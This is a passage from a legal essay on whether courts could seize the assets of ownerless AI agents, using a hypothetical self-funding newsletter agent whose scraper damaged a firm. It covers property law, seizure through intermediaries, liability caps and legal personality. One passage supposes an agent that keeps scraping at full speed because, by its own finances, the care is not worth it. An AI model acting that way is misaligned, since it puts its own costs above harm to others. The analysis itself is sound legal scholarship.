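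A lien that followed coins everywhere would also cause trouble for the people the agent paid. Harmer bought his ship without knowing about the collision and still took it subject to the lien, but a ship is at least a large and rare purchase. If the same rule applied to the $25 a month that the newsletter spends on email and other tools, every supplier would have to investigate its customers' pasts before accepting a payment. A workable lien would have to exempt people who supplied something in return and did not know about the claim.

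A public model is the hardest part to justify seizing. Thousands of businesses might use the same weights as the newsletter, and a lien on the weights would affect all of them. A sale would raise nothing, because buyers could download the same file for free. Weights owned by a private company could be worth a great deal, but then the claimant could sue a known developer. Unless the weights themselves were defective, there would be little reason to make the developer or the other users pay.

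### Whether anyone can own it

A lien needs property to attach to. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that some software is not property. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on a blockchain that makes digital money harder to trace. Users pay the same amount into a shared pool, and each gets a password for withdrawing that amount to a different wallet. With enough users, an observer cannot tell which deposit funded which withdrawal.

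The programs were smart contracts, which carry out transactions automatically when a user prompts them. The developers could originally change the contracts that ran the pools, but in 2020 they permanently removed this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 of the contracts unchangeable. North Korean hackers later used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it. Six users sued. One had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and others wanted to protect themselves from harassment or theft.

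The sanctions law let the government block property in which a foreign person had an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership requires at least some control, including the power to keep others out. Nobody could alter or remove the unchangeable contracts or stop anyone from using them, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them. He noted that they kept running despite the sanctions, and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their assets. He suggested that Congress could rewrite the law to cover such software but the court could not.

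Unlike the smart contracts in *Van Loon*, the newsletter can be owned, even if no one owns it now. Its files are on an ordinary server, an heir might already own them, and someone who found the passwords could take over the business. *Van Loon* would matter more for an agent whose deployer had written its essential functions into unchangeable smart contracts. The more completely the deployer had given up control, the stronger the argument that there was no property for a court to take.

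Willett was interpreting a 1977 sanctions law, and a court dealing with liens or forfeiture might define property differently. The law firm BCLP adds in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* that many decentralised organisations keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would probably not apply to them. The ruling also concerned the programs, not the money that passed through them. Willett described the coins in the pools as the hackers' assets, and he did not have to decide who, if anyone, owns coins that an unchangeable program holds on no one's behalf.

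The UK Parliament has removed an obstacle to treating digital things as property. English courts traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt, which the holder enforces by suing. Digital coins did not clearly belong to either group. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither. The Act does not list the things that qualify. According to a UK government factsheet, courts will test each kind of digital asset separately.

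One of the main tests is whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's. Coins pass because nobody can spend the same coin twice. According to the solicitors Pinsent Masons, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that information fails this test and took a similar view of digital files and email accounts. If the firm copied the newsletter's memory, the newsletter would still have it.

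Courts have started to distinguish digital things that can be property from pure information. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered whether a man could be guilty of stealing gold pieces in the online game RuneScape. The Law Gazette reports that Lord Justice Popplewell overturned a ruling that the gold was pure information, calling the pieces "real functional things distinct from the code which creates them". Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) explains that the pieces were rivalrous because once a player used one up, no one else could use it. The court was deciding what counts as property under the Theft Act and left open how civil law should treat such gold.

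On this approach, the newsletter's coins are very likely property. Its prepaid computing may be too, because it is a contractual right against the hosting company, and English law would have recognised such a right as property before the 2025 Act. The model weights and the memory are information, and any copyright in them would belong to whoever created them, not the newsletter. A running instance is activity on somebody else's computer. The third premise is therefore much more plausible if "the thing" means the agent's money and contractual rights than if it means the agent itself. Arresting a fund can still pay a victim, but it does little to support the idea that the software is the defendant.

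Even coins, which are property, do not get every remedy that protects physical goods. In *Yuen v Li*, decided in March 2026, a man alleged that his former wife had taken more than 2,323 bitcoin from him. Vora reports that the court readily recognised bitcoin as property but struck out his claims for conversion and trespass to goods, because those claims apply only to tangible things. So a legislature that wanted to give the firm a lien on the newsletter's coins could not assume that the rules for ships would apply.

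## Whether a court can seize an AI agent

A court may accept that the newsletter's coins are property and still have no way to take them. The fourth premise of the argument from ships is that a court can seize an AI agent or its assets. To do this, the court needs power over the thing, usually because the thing is in its territory. It must also notify anyone with an interest in the thing and have someone who can carry out its order.

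A ship in port meets these requirements easily. An officer can board it, the crew will tell the owner, and the port authorities can stop it from sailing. The newsletter has no crew, and its wallet has no obvious location.

A court may be unable to order the forfeiture of something it does not control. In September 2026, according to Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control*, a divided US appeals court ruled that a forfeiture case against a foreign defendant's property can proceed only if the court has at least constructive control of that property. Roughly, this means the power to decide what happens to something that another person holds, such as money in a bank that will obey the court. The judges based the requirement on the constitutional right to due process. If the same rule applied to ownerless agents, a court could not declare the newsletter's wallet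 forfeit before anyone had found the key.

### Suing a domain name

The closest digital precedent is a 1999 US law against cybersquatting, which is registering a domain name that copies someone else's trademark in order to profit from it. Some cybersquatters live abroad or cannot be found, so Congress let trademark owners sue the domain name itself.

*False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden* (govinfo) sets out the procedure. The trademark owner must show that the domain name violates its rights, and either that US courts have no power over the person responsible or that a diligent search failed to find that person. The search must include sending notice to the postal and email addresses the person gave when registering the name, and publishing a notice as the court directs. These steps also count as formal delivery of the court papers.

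A domain name has no physical location, so the statute assigns it one, normally the district of the company that registered it or keeps the register. Once that company receives a stamped copy of the complaint, it must give the court control of the registration and leave the name unchanged until the case ends. If the claimant wins, the court can order the name cancelled, forfeited or transferred.

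A similar statute for AI agents would set how hard the firm harmed by the newsletter must search for a responsible person. The firm could write to the addresses on the hosting account and publish a notice, without having to prove that the deployer was dead. *Pennoyer v. Neff* suggests that this search requirement may be too lenient.

The domain-name procedure works because somebody within the court's jurisdiction can change the register. On 3 September 2001, two drilling companies, Global Marine and Santa Fe, announced a merger under the name GlobalSantaFe. Less than a day later, somebody in Korea registered globalsantafe.com. In *GlobalSantaFe Corp. v. Globalsantafe.com* (2003), the companies sued the domain name in Virginia, sent notice to the registrant's listed addresses and advertised in two Korean newspapers. Nobody appeared in court to contest the claim, and the court ordered the domain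 name transferred.

Carrying out that order involved Hangang, the Korean registrar, which sells domain names to the public, and VeriSign, the registry in Dulles, Virginia, which keeps the master list of all ".com" names. Hangang had already given the Virginia court control of the registration. But the contact person for the name, who had stayed away from the American case, then persuaded a court in Seoul to forbid the transfer, and Hangang did not complete it. Ellis refused to defer to the Seoul court because his court had taken control of the name first, and under a long-standing American rule the first court to do so can exclude others. He ordered VeriSign to disable the name by removing it from the list that directs traffic to ".com" sites.

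This only partly succeeded. Anyone who typed in the name would get an error message, but GlobalSantaFe could not use the name because it was still registered to its Korean holder. GlobalSantaFe had not asked for the registration to be deleted. Ellis thought he could have ordered VeriSign to delete it, although VeriSign's contracts normally left such decisions to the registrar.

Other cases confirm that jurisdiction depends heavily on where the register is. In *Cable News Network LP, LLLP v. Cnnews. Com* (2001), a Virginia court kept jurisdiction over a domain name that had been moved to a Chinese registrar, because the registry was still in Virginia. The toy company Mattel sued several domain names in New York, but an appeals court held, in a judgment published by Justia, that it could sue them only where a registrar, registry or similar body had registered them. Finnegan's *Summer 2012 Issue*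 (2012) describes a claimant, Vizer, that relied on the location of ICANN, which manages the domain name system. The court dismissed the case because ICANN does not itself register names. Ellis acknowledged a "significant gap" in the law where the registry, the registrar and the holder are all abroad, and expected some people to choose foreign domain endings to avoid American courts.

In *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent "Robot Lawyers"* (2022), Loy proposes extending this approach to AI software that gives legal advice without a human lawyer's supervision. Loy accepts that code has no inherent value for a lien to attach to, and suggests a lien on the software's revenue instead. Claimants could also seek damages, which they cannot get from a domain name. The court in *Harrods Limited v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* explained that Harrods could not bring any claim that might make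 the absent owner personally liable. Loy's proposal could respect that limit if the damages came only from the revenue.

However, a ".com" name is useful only while it is on VeriSign's list, and there is no such list of AI agents. A court would have to enforce a lien on revenue through some other business. The newsletter's subscribers pay automatically, so a court could order the company that processes their payments to hold back the $200 a month. But the newsletter needs $180 of that to cover its costs, so taking all of it would eventually shut the newsletter down and end the revenue.

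A claim against the newsletter's wallet also raises a constitutional difficulty. Ellis relied on an appeals court ruling that a claim against a domain name is fair when the name is the source of the dispute. The wallet is less directly connected to the harm, since it only paid for the server that ran the scraper. The firm could reply that the money came from the same business that corrupted its records, which is a much closer connection than the one in *Shaffer v. Heitner*. The Supreme Court also left open in *Shaffer* whether the presence of property might be enough when the claimant has no other court available. Because there is no living defendant, the firm could make a good case that no other court is available to it.

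### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

The newsletter's $3,000 would be easiest to seize if it were in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each. The company that issues the tokens holds reserves to back them, and it can program them so that it can block transfers from a particular wallet, whoever has the key.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act requires licensed issuers to have the technical ability to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. It became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to challenge. A court could therefore order the issuer to freeze or seize the newsletter's tokens without knowing who started the agent.

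A much larger case shows how this might work. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. US investigators blame North Korea. On 23 November, the Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) announced a claim to forfeit part of the stolen money. Stone's *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (2026) reports that the claim covers USDC tokens, which their issuer, Circle, had frozen before the government filed. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win. The government would then have the money without needing the hackers' keys.

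The court had not ruled by late November, and freezing tokens does not return them to their owner. Bureaucracy Times points out that the government's figure of $2.9 billion combines frozen, seized and returned money without a breakdown. Even that total is less than half of what the hackers took. A freeze also works only if it comes before the holder exchanges the tokens for an asset that no issuer controls, and software can make that exchange at any hour.

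The firm would need more than a freeze to be sure of getting the newsletter's money. The barrister Gregory Nell, in *The Interaction Between Admiralty and Insolvency Law* (2009), contrasts arrest with a freezing order, which stops a defendant from disposing of assets but gives the claimant no priority over other creditors. Suppose the dead deployer's credit card company already had a $5,000 judgment enforceable against the wallet. It might collect the whole $3,000 while the firm waited for its hearing. A statute on claims against agents would therefore have to make the freeze count as an arrest, so that the money secured the firm's claim.

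### Coins on an exchange and coins behind a key

Many people leave their coins with an exchange, which controls the keys and shows each customer a balance. If the newsletter did this, the firm would be in much the same position as the Maryland creditor who collected Balk's money from Harris. A court could order the exchange to pay the balance to the firm, if the exchange was within the court's reach and willing to obey.

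An exchange will often have checked its customer's identity, so its records might well name the deployer. The claim against the wallet would still be useful, because the firm could trace and notify the deployer's heirs but would have nobody to sue. An agent with ordinary accounts and a dead deployer can therefore satisfy both the premise that nobody is liable and the premise that a court can seize something.

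Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, and if its holder doesn't use an exchange, only someone with the secret key can move it. In October 2025, the US government brought what it called its largest forfeiture action, against about 127,271 bitcoin worth some $15 billion. The Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that the coins came from investment frauds run by Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian business group. Chen was still at large and had personally held the keys to the wallets that once contained the coins, but the government already had custody of them when it announced the case.

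The government did not explain how it gained control of the coins. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* reports that Chen's lawyers challenged the case in March 2026, partly because of gaps in the government's account. The government took control first and asked the court for ownership afterwards. A judgment alone could not have moved the coins. If the government had lacked the keys and nobody who held them would cooperate, it could have won the case and still been unable to collect.

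A court that seizes an AI agent's coins has to keep the keys secure and decide who should get the coins. Daodu (2026), in *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*, reports that a former law enforcement officer in Britain went to prison for stealing 50 bitcoin that the authorities had seized. In a separate dispute over the 61,245 bitcoin held by the UK government, worth about $5.1 billion, a UK court ruled in October 2026 that Chinese law determines the fraud victims' rights.

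The newsletter's key may be easier to find than Chen's. A person can keep a key on paper in a safe, but software that pays its own bills must be able to use its key whenever a bill arrives. Often the key, or a password that gives access to it, will be on the server where the software runs, and the hosting company might be able to copy it on a court's orders. Unlike guarding a ship at the dock, copying the key would not stop others from using it, so the court's officer would have to transfer the coins at once to a wallet that only the court controlled.

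### Rented servers and sealed processors

The hosting company owns the newsletter's server, so a court with power over the company could order it to switch the server off and preserve the files, which might show what the scraper did to the firm's website. Such an order would stop the newsletter's scraper, but agents spread over many hosts may keep running after an order against any one host. If the company were abroad, it might be in Hangang's position, with a foreign court telling it to act and a local court telling it not to.

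A cooperative host needs legal protection, because it could face complaints from the agent's subscribers or from an heir. The cybersquatting statute protects registrars and registries from claims for damages unless they act in bad faith or with reckless disregard, for example by deliberately disobeying a court order. The same rule would suit hosting companies. It would give them a reason to comply and burden them less than a general duty to refuse service to unregistered agents.

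A company that operates one of the sealed processors Hu and Fangting describe can cut off its electricity, but may be unable to give the court the key to the agent's wallet. Unless the key is backed up or can be recovered, switching off the machine could leave the $3,000 in a wallet that nobody can open. The firm seeking payment would then have to choose between stopping the scraper and preserving its chance of being paid.

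Courts can generally seize digital assets when they can order an intermediary to act. VeriSign could disable a domain name, and Circle can replace frozen tokens. The intermediary must also be free to obey, as Hangang shows, and technically able to, unlike the operator of a sealed processor. Chen's bitcoin is the exception, since the government needed no help from an issuer or exchange once it had the coins. But somebody must first obtain the keys, which a national government may manage and a small business probably cannot. For programs like the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash, there is nobody a court could usefully order to act.

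The fourth premise is therefore true of only some agents, and which ones depends little on how intelligent or independent they are. If the newsletter kept $3,000 in stablecoins, a court could freeze the money with one order to the issuer, but if the same software kept that amount in bitcoin, the court might not be able to reach it.

### Delivering the papers

A court must normally give people a chance to defend their property. But warning them before the seizure could let the agent or a hidden owner move the money. A court could instead freeze the wallet first and send notice afterwards, as with the yacht in *Calero-Toledo*.

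Deciding where to send the notice is harder. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, faced this problem when it sued Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran an online trading service, in 2022. The DAO had no office and no registered representative. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the agency delivered its papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this at first, but after several cryptocurrency groups objected, he also had the CFTC serve the two founders of the trading service, who held tokens themselves. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and to shut down its website.

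The chat box was a reasonable place to leave the papers because there were people behind the website, and some of them were discussing the case online. The court also treated the DAO as an association of its members, so the case was an ordinary claim against a group of people. The newsletter has an email address, but nobody reads the messages. Its software might reply to the firm's lawyers, but this would not mean that anyone with a right to the money had seen the papers.

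Michalski (2018) argues in *How to Sue a Robot* that American procedure is badly prepared for robot defendants. There is no clear way to serve a summons on a robot. The rules about which court can hear a case are also hard to apply, because they allow a person or company to be sued on any matter in the place where it is at home, and property has no home in this sense, only a location.

Michalski describes a foreign company whose self-driving truck crashes in New Jersey and severs four of a man's fingers. If a human had been driving, the driver's decision to do business in New Jersey could have given its courts power over the company. A truck that is legally property cannot make such a decision. The man might therefore have to sue abroad, and Michalski expects he would probably give up. Michalski proposes a new type of jurisdiction, "in robotam", to supplement claims in personam.

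A claim against the truck might solve much of this problem without a new category of jurisdiction. The truck is in New Jersey after the crash, so a statute could let an officer tow it and fix the court papers to its windscreen. The company would then have to come to court to get the truck back. Michalski's proposal is more useful where there is no vehicle to tow, as with the newsletter, but it would still leave no one to receive the papers or argue against the claim.

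### Who would defend the agent

The people most likely to appear in court for the newsletter are those who want its money. An heir might claim the $3,000, although a lawyer could easily cost more than that. The hosting company might appear if it had unpaid bills. Subscribers who had paid in advance would have only a few dollars at stake. In the Ooki case, outside groups took part because the ruling could affect their industry, but such groups would have little reason to join a case about one newsletter.

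If nobody appears to contest a claim, a court may accept the claimant's facts too readily. In the GlobalSantaFe case, Ellis noted that the court treated the facts in the complaint as admitted once the domain name's holder failed to respond. That did little harm, since anyone could see that the domain name matched the company's name. In the newsletter case, a stranger could lose their savings if the court were mistaken about who owned the wallet.

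The law could require claimants to prove their case even when nobody opposes it. The court could order the hosting company to supply its records, so the firm could match them with its own website logs. This would make a $3,000 claim more expensive to bring, but most of the evidence would come from companies that already have it.

A court could also keep the money frozen for perhaps a year after judgment before paying the firm. The firm would have to wait, but an heir or the wallet's real owner would have longer to find out about the case. If the court learned during that time that it had frozen the wrong wallet, it could release the tokens. After payment, the owner would have to recover the money from the firm, which might already have spent it.

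## Whether the thing is worth enough

The fifth premise of the argument from ships is that the thing is worth enough to compensate victims or to induce care. A claim against a thing cannot pay more than the thing is worth, so this premise depends on how much an agent's assets are worth compared with the harm it can do. Even if the seizure went perfectly, the firm harmed by the newsletter would collect only $3,000 of its $40,000 loss.

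Lawmakers have imposed similar caps since ancient Rome. Roman law had two, noxal surrender and the peculium. Both belonged to the law of slavery and protected slaveowners' money. Scholars of AI study them because slaves made decisions and did business without legal personality. The rules were still unjust, and enslaved people are not comparable to software. A third cap, the limit on a shipowner's liability, is still in force.

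### Roman slaves and their owners

When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the slave's owner. Under the rule of noxal surrender, the owner could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, so the wrong never had to cost the owner more than the slave's price. A similar rule covered animals. The claim followed the slave to a new owner, much as a maritime lien follows a ship, but it generally lapsed if the slave died before the case began.

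If the heirs to an AI agent had the same choice, they could hand over the newsletter and its wallet and owe nothing more. The firm would get $3,000 and a business that makes $240 a year.

The peculium concerned contracts. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) explains that Rome's conquests after the second century BC greatly increased the number of slaves, and that owners left more of their business to them. Under the older law, an owner could profit from a slave's contracts without having to honour them. Suppliers and customers were reluctant to deal on those terms, so the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually introduced six remedies against owners.

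One of these remedies was limited to the peculium, a fund that the slave managed but the owner legally owned. Someone who had contracted with the slave could sue the owner for up to the value of the fund, minus whatever the slave owed the owner. Suppose a fund held 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owed 6,000 to the owner and 8,000 to suppliers. The suppliers would get only 4,000. If the owner had known that the slave was trading with the fund, another remedy made the owner and the suppliers share it in proportion to what each was owed, so the suppliers would get about 5,700.

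The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital peculium, a fixed sum that would back an AI system's transactions. Heine and Quintavalla think it sensible to let an AI system do business up to an amount of liability set in advance, but they point out that three of the six Roman remedies had no such cap. An owner was fully liable after putting a slave in charge of a ship, appointing a slave to run a shop or other business, or ordering or later approving a particular deal. For ships and businesses, the liability covered only the activities the owner had authorised. They want modern law to offer a similar range of rules, depending on what an AI system does and on whose authority. They do not treat Roman law as a blueprint, partly because slaves, unlike AI systems, could think and feel.

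This is a useful correction to proposals that copy only the cap, but it helps the newsletter's victim very little, because all six remedies were claims against an owner over contracts. The newsletter's email supplier could ask how much is in the wallet before giving it credit, but the firm had no such chance. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that insurance could pay for harm outside contracts, so even they do not expect the fund to cover every claim.

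### The *Titanic* and the *Dali*

American law lets a shipowner limit their total liability after an accident, however large the loss. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 sets the limit at the value of the ship plus its pending freight (the money due for the voyage), according to a briefing from the US International Trade Commission. To qualify, the owner must prove that they had no "privity or knowledge" of the negligence, which roughly means that they neither took part in it nor knew about it.

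The law values the ship after the accident, so a worse accident can leave less money for the victims. The *Titanic* is the extreme case. After it sank, its owners faced claims of some $16 million and sought to limit their liability to about $92,000, less than one cent for each dollar claimed.

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within a week the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Ship Owner in Bridge Collapse Seeks to Limit Its Liability* (2024), they reached this figure by subtracting the expected costs of repair and salvage from the ship's value before the crash, which they put at up to $90 million. The cap would cover 1 to 2 per cent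 of the disaster's expected cost of $2–4 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *Baltimore Boxship's Owner Tries to Limit Liability to $44 Million*.

The victims have recovered more than 50 times the proposed cap from two settlements alone. The companies agreed to pay the US government $102 million for the clean-up, as Simpson (2026) reports in *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*. *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, May 2026) puts the state's settlement at $2.25 billion. The workers' families settled for undisclosed amounts. In June the judge postponed the civil trial indefinitely, because the companies had settled most of the remaining claims just before it was due to start.

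By late August, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the 54 original claims. The judge then dismissed most of the rest under *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars claims for lost income unless the claimant's own property was physically damaged. Dockworkers could not recover lost income, but the city could pursue its claim for a damaged water main. The case was not over in late 2026. Kunzelman (2026), in *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, reports that federal prosecutors have charged two Synergy companies with crimes including misconduct causing death, and a judge has set the criminal trial for October 2027.

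The *Dali* case is therefore weak evidence that claims against things can compensate victims. The ship was worth a small fraction of the damage, and the victims recovered billions because two companies and their insurers paid. If the ship had been ownerless, the victims would have had to share whatever a court could get for it and its freight.

The rule from *Robins Dry Dock* could also matter for AI agents, which often cause financial loss without damaging property. The firm's customers, for example, might lose money because they could not place orders, but they would probably have no claim. The firm itself might have to argue that corrupted records count as damaged property. Excluding claims for purely financial loss leaves more of a small fund for the remaining victims.

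Few people defend the limit on shipowners' liability as fair to victims. *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who saw "not much justice in this rule" but justified it by convenience. The practical argument is that insurers may refuse to cover an unlimited risk, or may charge so much that shipping becomes very expensive. A cap can therefore help victims if it makes insurance available. An ownerless agent normally has no insurance, so a cap would limit what its victims could recover without giving them this benefit.

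Carey also expects AI to make the caps harder to break. The main international convention lets victims recover more than the limit only in very rare cases, and if software makes the decisions on board, they may be unable to show that the shipowner was at fault. A similar cap for AI agents could discourage deployers from monitoring them, as agency law can. A deployer who never read the newsletter's logs could plausibly deny knowing that its scraper was overloading websites.

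Congress could repeal the 1851 Act, which caps shipowners' liability, and victims could then pursue all of a shipowner's assets. Repealing a cap would not help the newsletter's victim, because there are no assets beyond the wallet.

### How assets affect care

The premise could still be true if the threat of losing its assets made an agent, or the person behind it, more careful. Economists have had a good account of this question for decades, although Heine (2025), in *Autonomous Decision-Making as a Challenge for Legal Research*, concludes that the economic analysis of law does not yet have a clear answer to the wider problem of accountability for AI.

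Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. A party with assets y that might cause harm L therefore takes care as if the harm were the smaller of the two. If the party must pay for any harm it causes and is neutral towards risk, it will take a precaution only if:

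c ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × min(y, L)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ is the probability of harm without it, p₁ is the probability of harm with it, and min(y, L) is the smaller of the party's assets, y, and the harm, L.

Suppose that an agent could cause $10 million of harm, and that a $300,000 safety system would cut the chance of this from 10% to 2%. The expected harm would fall from $1 million to $200,000, a gain to society of $800,000, so the system is well worth buying. But if the responsible party has only $1 million, its expected payment falls from $100,000 to $20,000, a saving of just $80,000. It will buy the system only if its assets are at least $3.75 million, since 8% of $3.75 million is $300,000.

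| Party's assets | Expected saving to the party | Buys the $300,000 system? |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | No |
| $1m | $80,000 | No |
| $3.75m | $300,000 | Breaks even |
| $5m | $400,000 | Yes |
| $10m or more | $800,000 | Yes |

Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because a party that takes proper care then owes nothing if harm occurs anyway. In this example, a party without the safety system would expect to lose 10% of its assets, and a party with it would expect to lose none. Buying the system becomes worthwhile for a party with $3 million in assets, instead of $3.75 million. A party with $1 million would still not buy it.

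The threshold also depends on whether the precaution takes effort or money. Shavell assumed that it takes effort. If the party instead pays the $300,000 out of its own assets, the strict-liability threshold drops slightly to $3.675 million, because in the 2% of cases where harm still occurs, the party would have lost that money to the victims anyway. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) discusses this distinction between monetary and non-monetary care.

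A shortage of assets affects whether a party launches an agent as well as how much care it takes afterwards. The party with $1 million and no safety system expects to pay $100,000 for an agent that causes $1 million of harm on average. If the agent would bring in a profit of $150,000 before liability, the party would gain by launching it, although everyone else would lose far more than that.

Real people may also be careful because they fear prison, want to protect their reputation or don't want to hurt anyone. Shavell's result is about what financial liability adds to these motives, and it adds little for a poor defendant.

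### When the deployer has walked away

A judgment-proof party in Shavell's model loses everything it has. The deployer of an ownerless agent may lose less, because a claim against the wallet does not reach the deployer's other property. A deployer who has died, or has given up any hope of using the wallet, does not lose the $3,000 either.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish judgment-proof defendants, who cannot pay, from disappearing defendants, who escape being held to account. Earlier scholars had often treated the two problems as one. Their effects multiply. In the safety example, a deployer with $5 million who will certainly face a claim expects to save $400,000 and buys the system. So does a deployer with $10 million who has a 50% chance of escaping. But a deployer with $5 million and a 50% chance of escaping expects to save only $200,000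 and does not buy it. A deployer who is sure to escape saves nothing, however rich.

One objection is that deployers make many safety decisions before they disappear. The newsletter's deployer chose the scraper's settings while alive and probably hoped to spend the profits, so a law allowing claims against the wallet might have encouraged some care. But the wallet would have held even less then than it does now, and the deployer could have protected the profits by withdrawing them every month.

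Shavell takes a party's assets as given, but a deployer can choose how much to leave in an agent's wallet. If victims can reach only the wallet, the deployer has good reason to keep it nearly empty. Shipowners do something similar when they put each vessel in a separate company, but each company still owns a ship. An agent can run on a rented server with a few weeks' expenses in its account.

The agent itself might respond to the threat of losing its money, as Arbel and colleagues hope AI systems can, but it would face the same problem as any other poor defendant. Suppose that slowing down the scraper would cost the newsletter $500 in lost work and cut the chance of the $40,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by $1,600, but the newsletter, with $3,000 to lose, would save only $120. An agent that reasoned perfectly about its own finances would therefore keep scraping at full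 speed unless it had more than $12,500 in its wallet.

Requiring insurance or a bond could put more money behind the agent, but somebody has to arrange it before the harm occurs.

### Value that disappears after the harm

The newsletter had $3,000 on the day of the damage, but it could have much less by the time the firm wins its case. The *Dali* lost about half its value in the crash, but the damaged ship was still there to repair or scrap, whereas an agent's assets can disappear without anyone damaging them.

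Even if nobody moves the coins out of the wallet, an agent that is losing money will spend them. If news of the damage made half the newsletter's subscribers leave, the business would lose $80 a month and the wallet would fall to $2,040 within a year. A freeze would preserve the coins, but the newsletter could no longer use its savings to cover the monthly loss and would probably close.

Prepaid computing runs out as it is used. If the newsletter had also paid for a year of server time worth $480, its assets on the day of the damage would be $3,480. The wallet would then fall by only $40 a month, since the server bill was already paid. By the end of the year, the firm would find $2,520 in the wallet and an expired server contract.

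The business may be hard to sell too. A buyer might have paid a little for a newsletter that made $240 a year, but one that loses $960 a year is worth nothing unless the buyer can win subscribers back or cut costs.

The problem is more serious when the harm comes from the model itself rather than from something like the scraper's settings. Customers may avoid a model known for deceiving people or breaking into computers, and a buyer would have to spend money finding out whether retraining had fixed it. The highest bidders for an unrepaired model might want it because of what it did, so auctioning it to compensate the first victim could lead to more victims. If the court destroyed the model instead, the public would be safer but the victim would get nothing from it. Courts seldom face this choice with a ship, since a buyer can repair the hull and hire a better crew.

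A court may therefore be able to sanction an AI agent, as Leibo and colleagues want, and still have almost nothing to give the victim.

Some ownerless agents may still have enough money to cover a claim. An agent with $3 million could pay for the firm's loss 75 times over, and even the newsletter could pay for a small mistake. But if freezing the newsletter's wallet and proving the claim cost $2,000, and those costs came out first, as they do with a ship, only $1,000 would be left. That would fully compensate only a victim who had lost $1,000 or less, and few people would go to court over so small a loss. For larger losses, the case would be worth bringing only if the agent had saved far more than it needed to keep running and had not spent or moved the money before the court acted.

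## Giving the agent legal personality

A court can seize an AI agent's property without treating the agent as a person. Sarch and Abbott recount that in 2015 Swiss police seized a piece of software called Random Darknet Shopper. It was part of an art project and received $100 in bitcoin every week to spend at an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery had displayed. The authorities eventually returned the software and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy, without having to decide whether software could own what it had bought or be charged with a crime.

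Legal personality would change what the newsletter's victim could claim. If the newsletter were a person, the $3,000 would belong to it. An heir could not keep the money by proving that they knew nothing about the scraper, and the dead deployer's credit card company could not take it. A person, unlike a thing, also owes a judgment until somebody pays it, so the firm could collect from later earnings. After the firm had emptied the wallet, the newsletter would still owe $37,000, which would take about 154 years to pay at $240 a year. Personality would therefore help most when the agent had a good income or other people had a claim to its money.

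Alexander and colleagues see the main advantage of treating an AI system as a fictional person, like a company, instead of an object as being that it could own property, make contracts and appear in court. Legislators could write an act of incorporation listing the software, hardware and outputs that belong to the new entity, without having to discover what an AI system really is. For the newsletter, such a list could tie the scraper that did the damage to the wallet that holds the money.

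### A status for agents without sponsors

Leibo and colleagues treat personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart. An AI agent could be sanctioned without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious. They borrow this idea from research on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who pointed out that someone can have a right to use land but no right to sell it. Governments have also given legal personality to things without minds. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize local Māori people's relationship to it as an ancestor.

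Two simpler arrangements would keep a human responsible. Under the first, every agent has an owner, who can change or destroy it and is responsible for it. Under the second, it has a guardian, who manages its affairs and represents it in court, much as a board of directors does for a company. Leibo and colleagues reject both because an owner or guardian can die or disappear, and conclude that ownerless agents need a default status.

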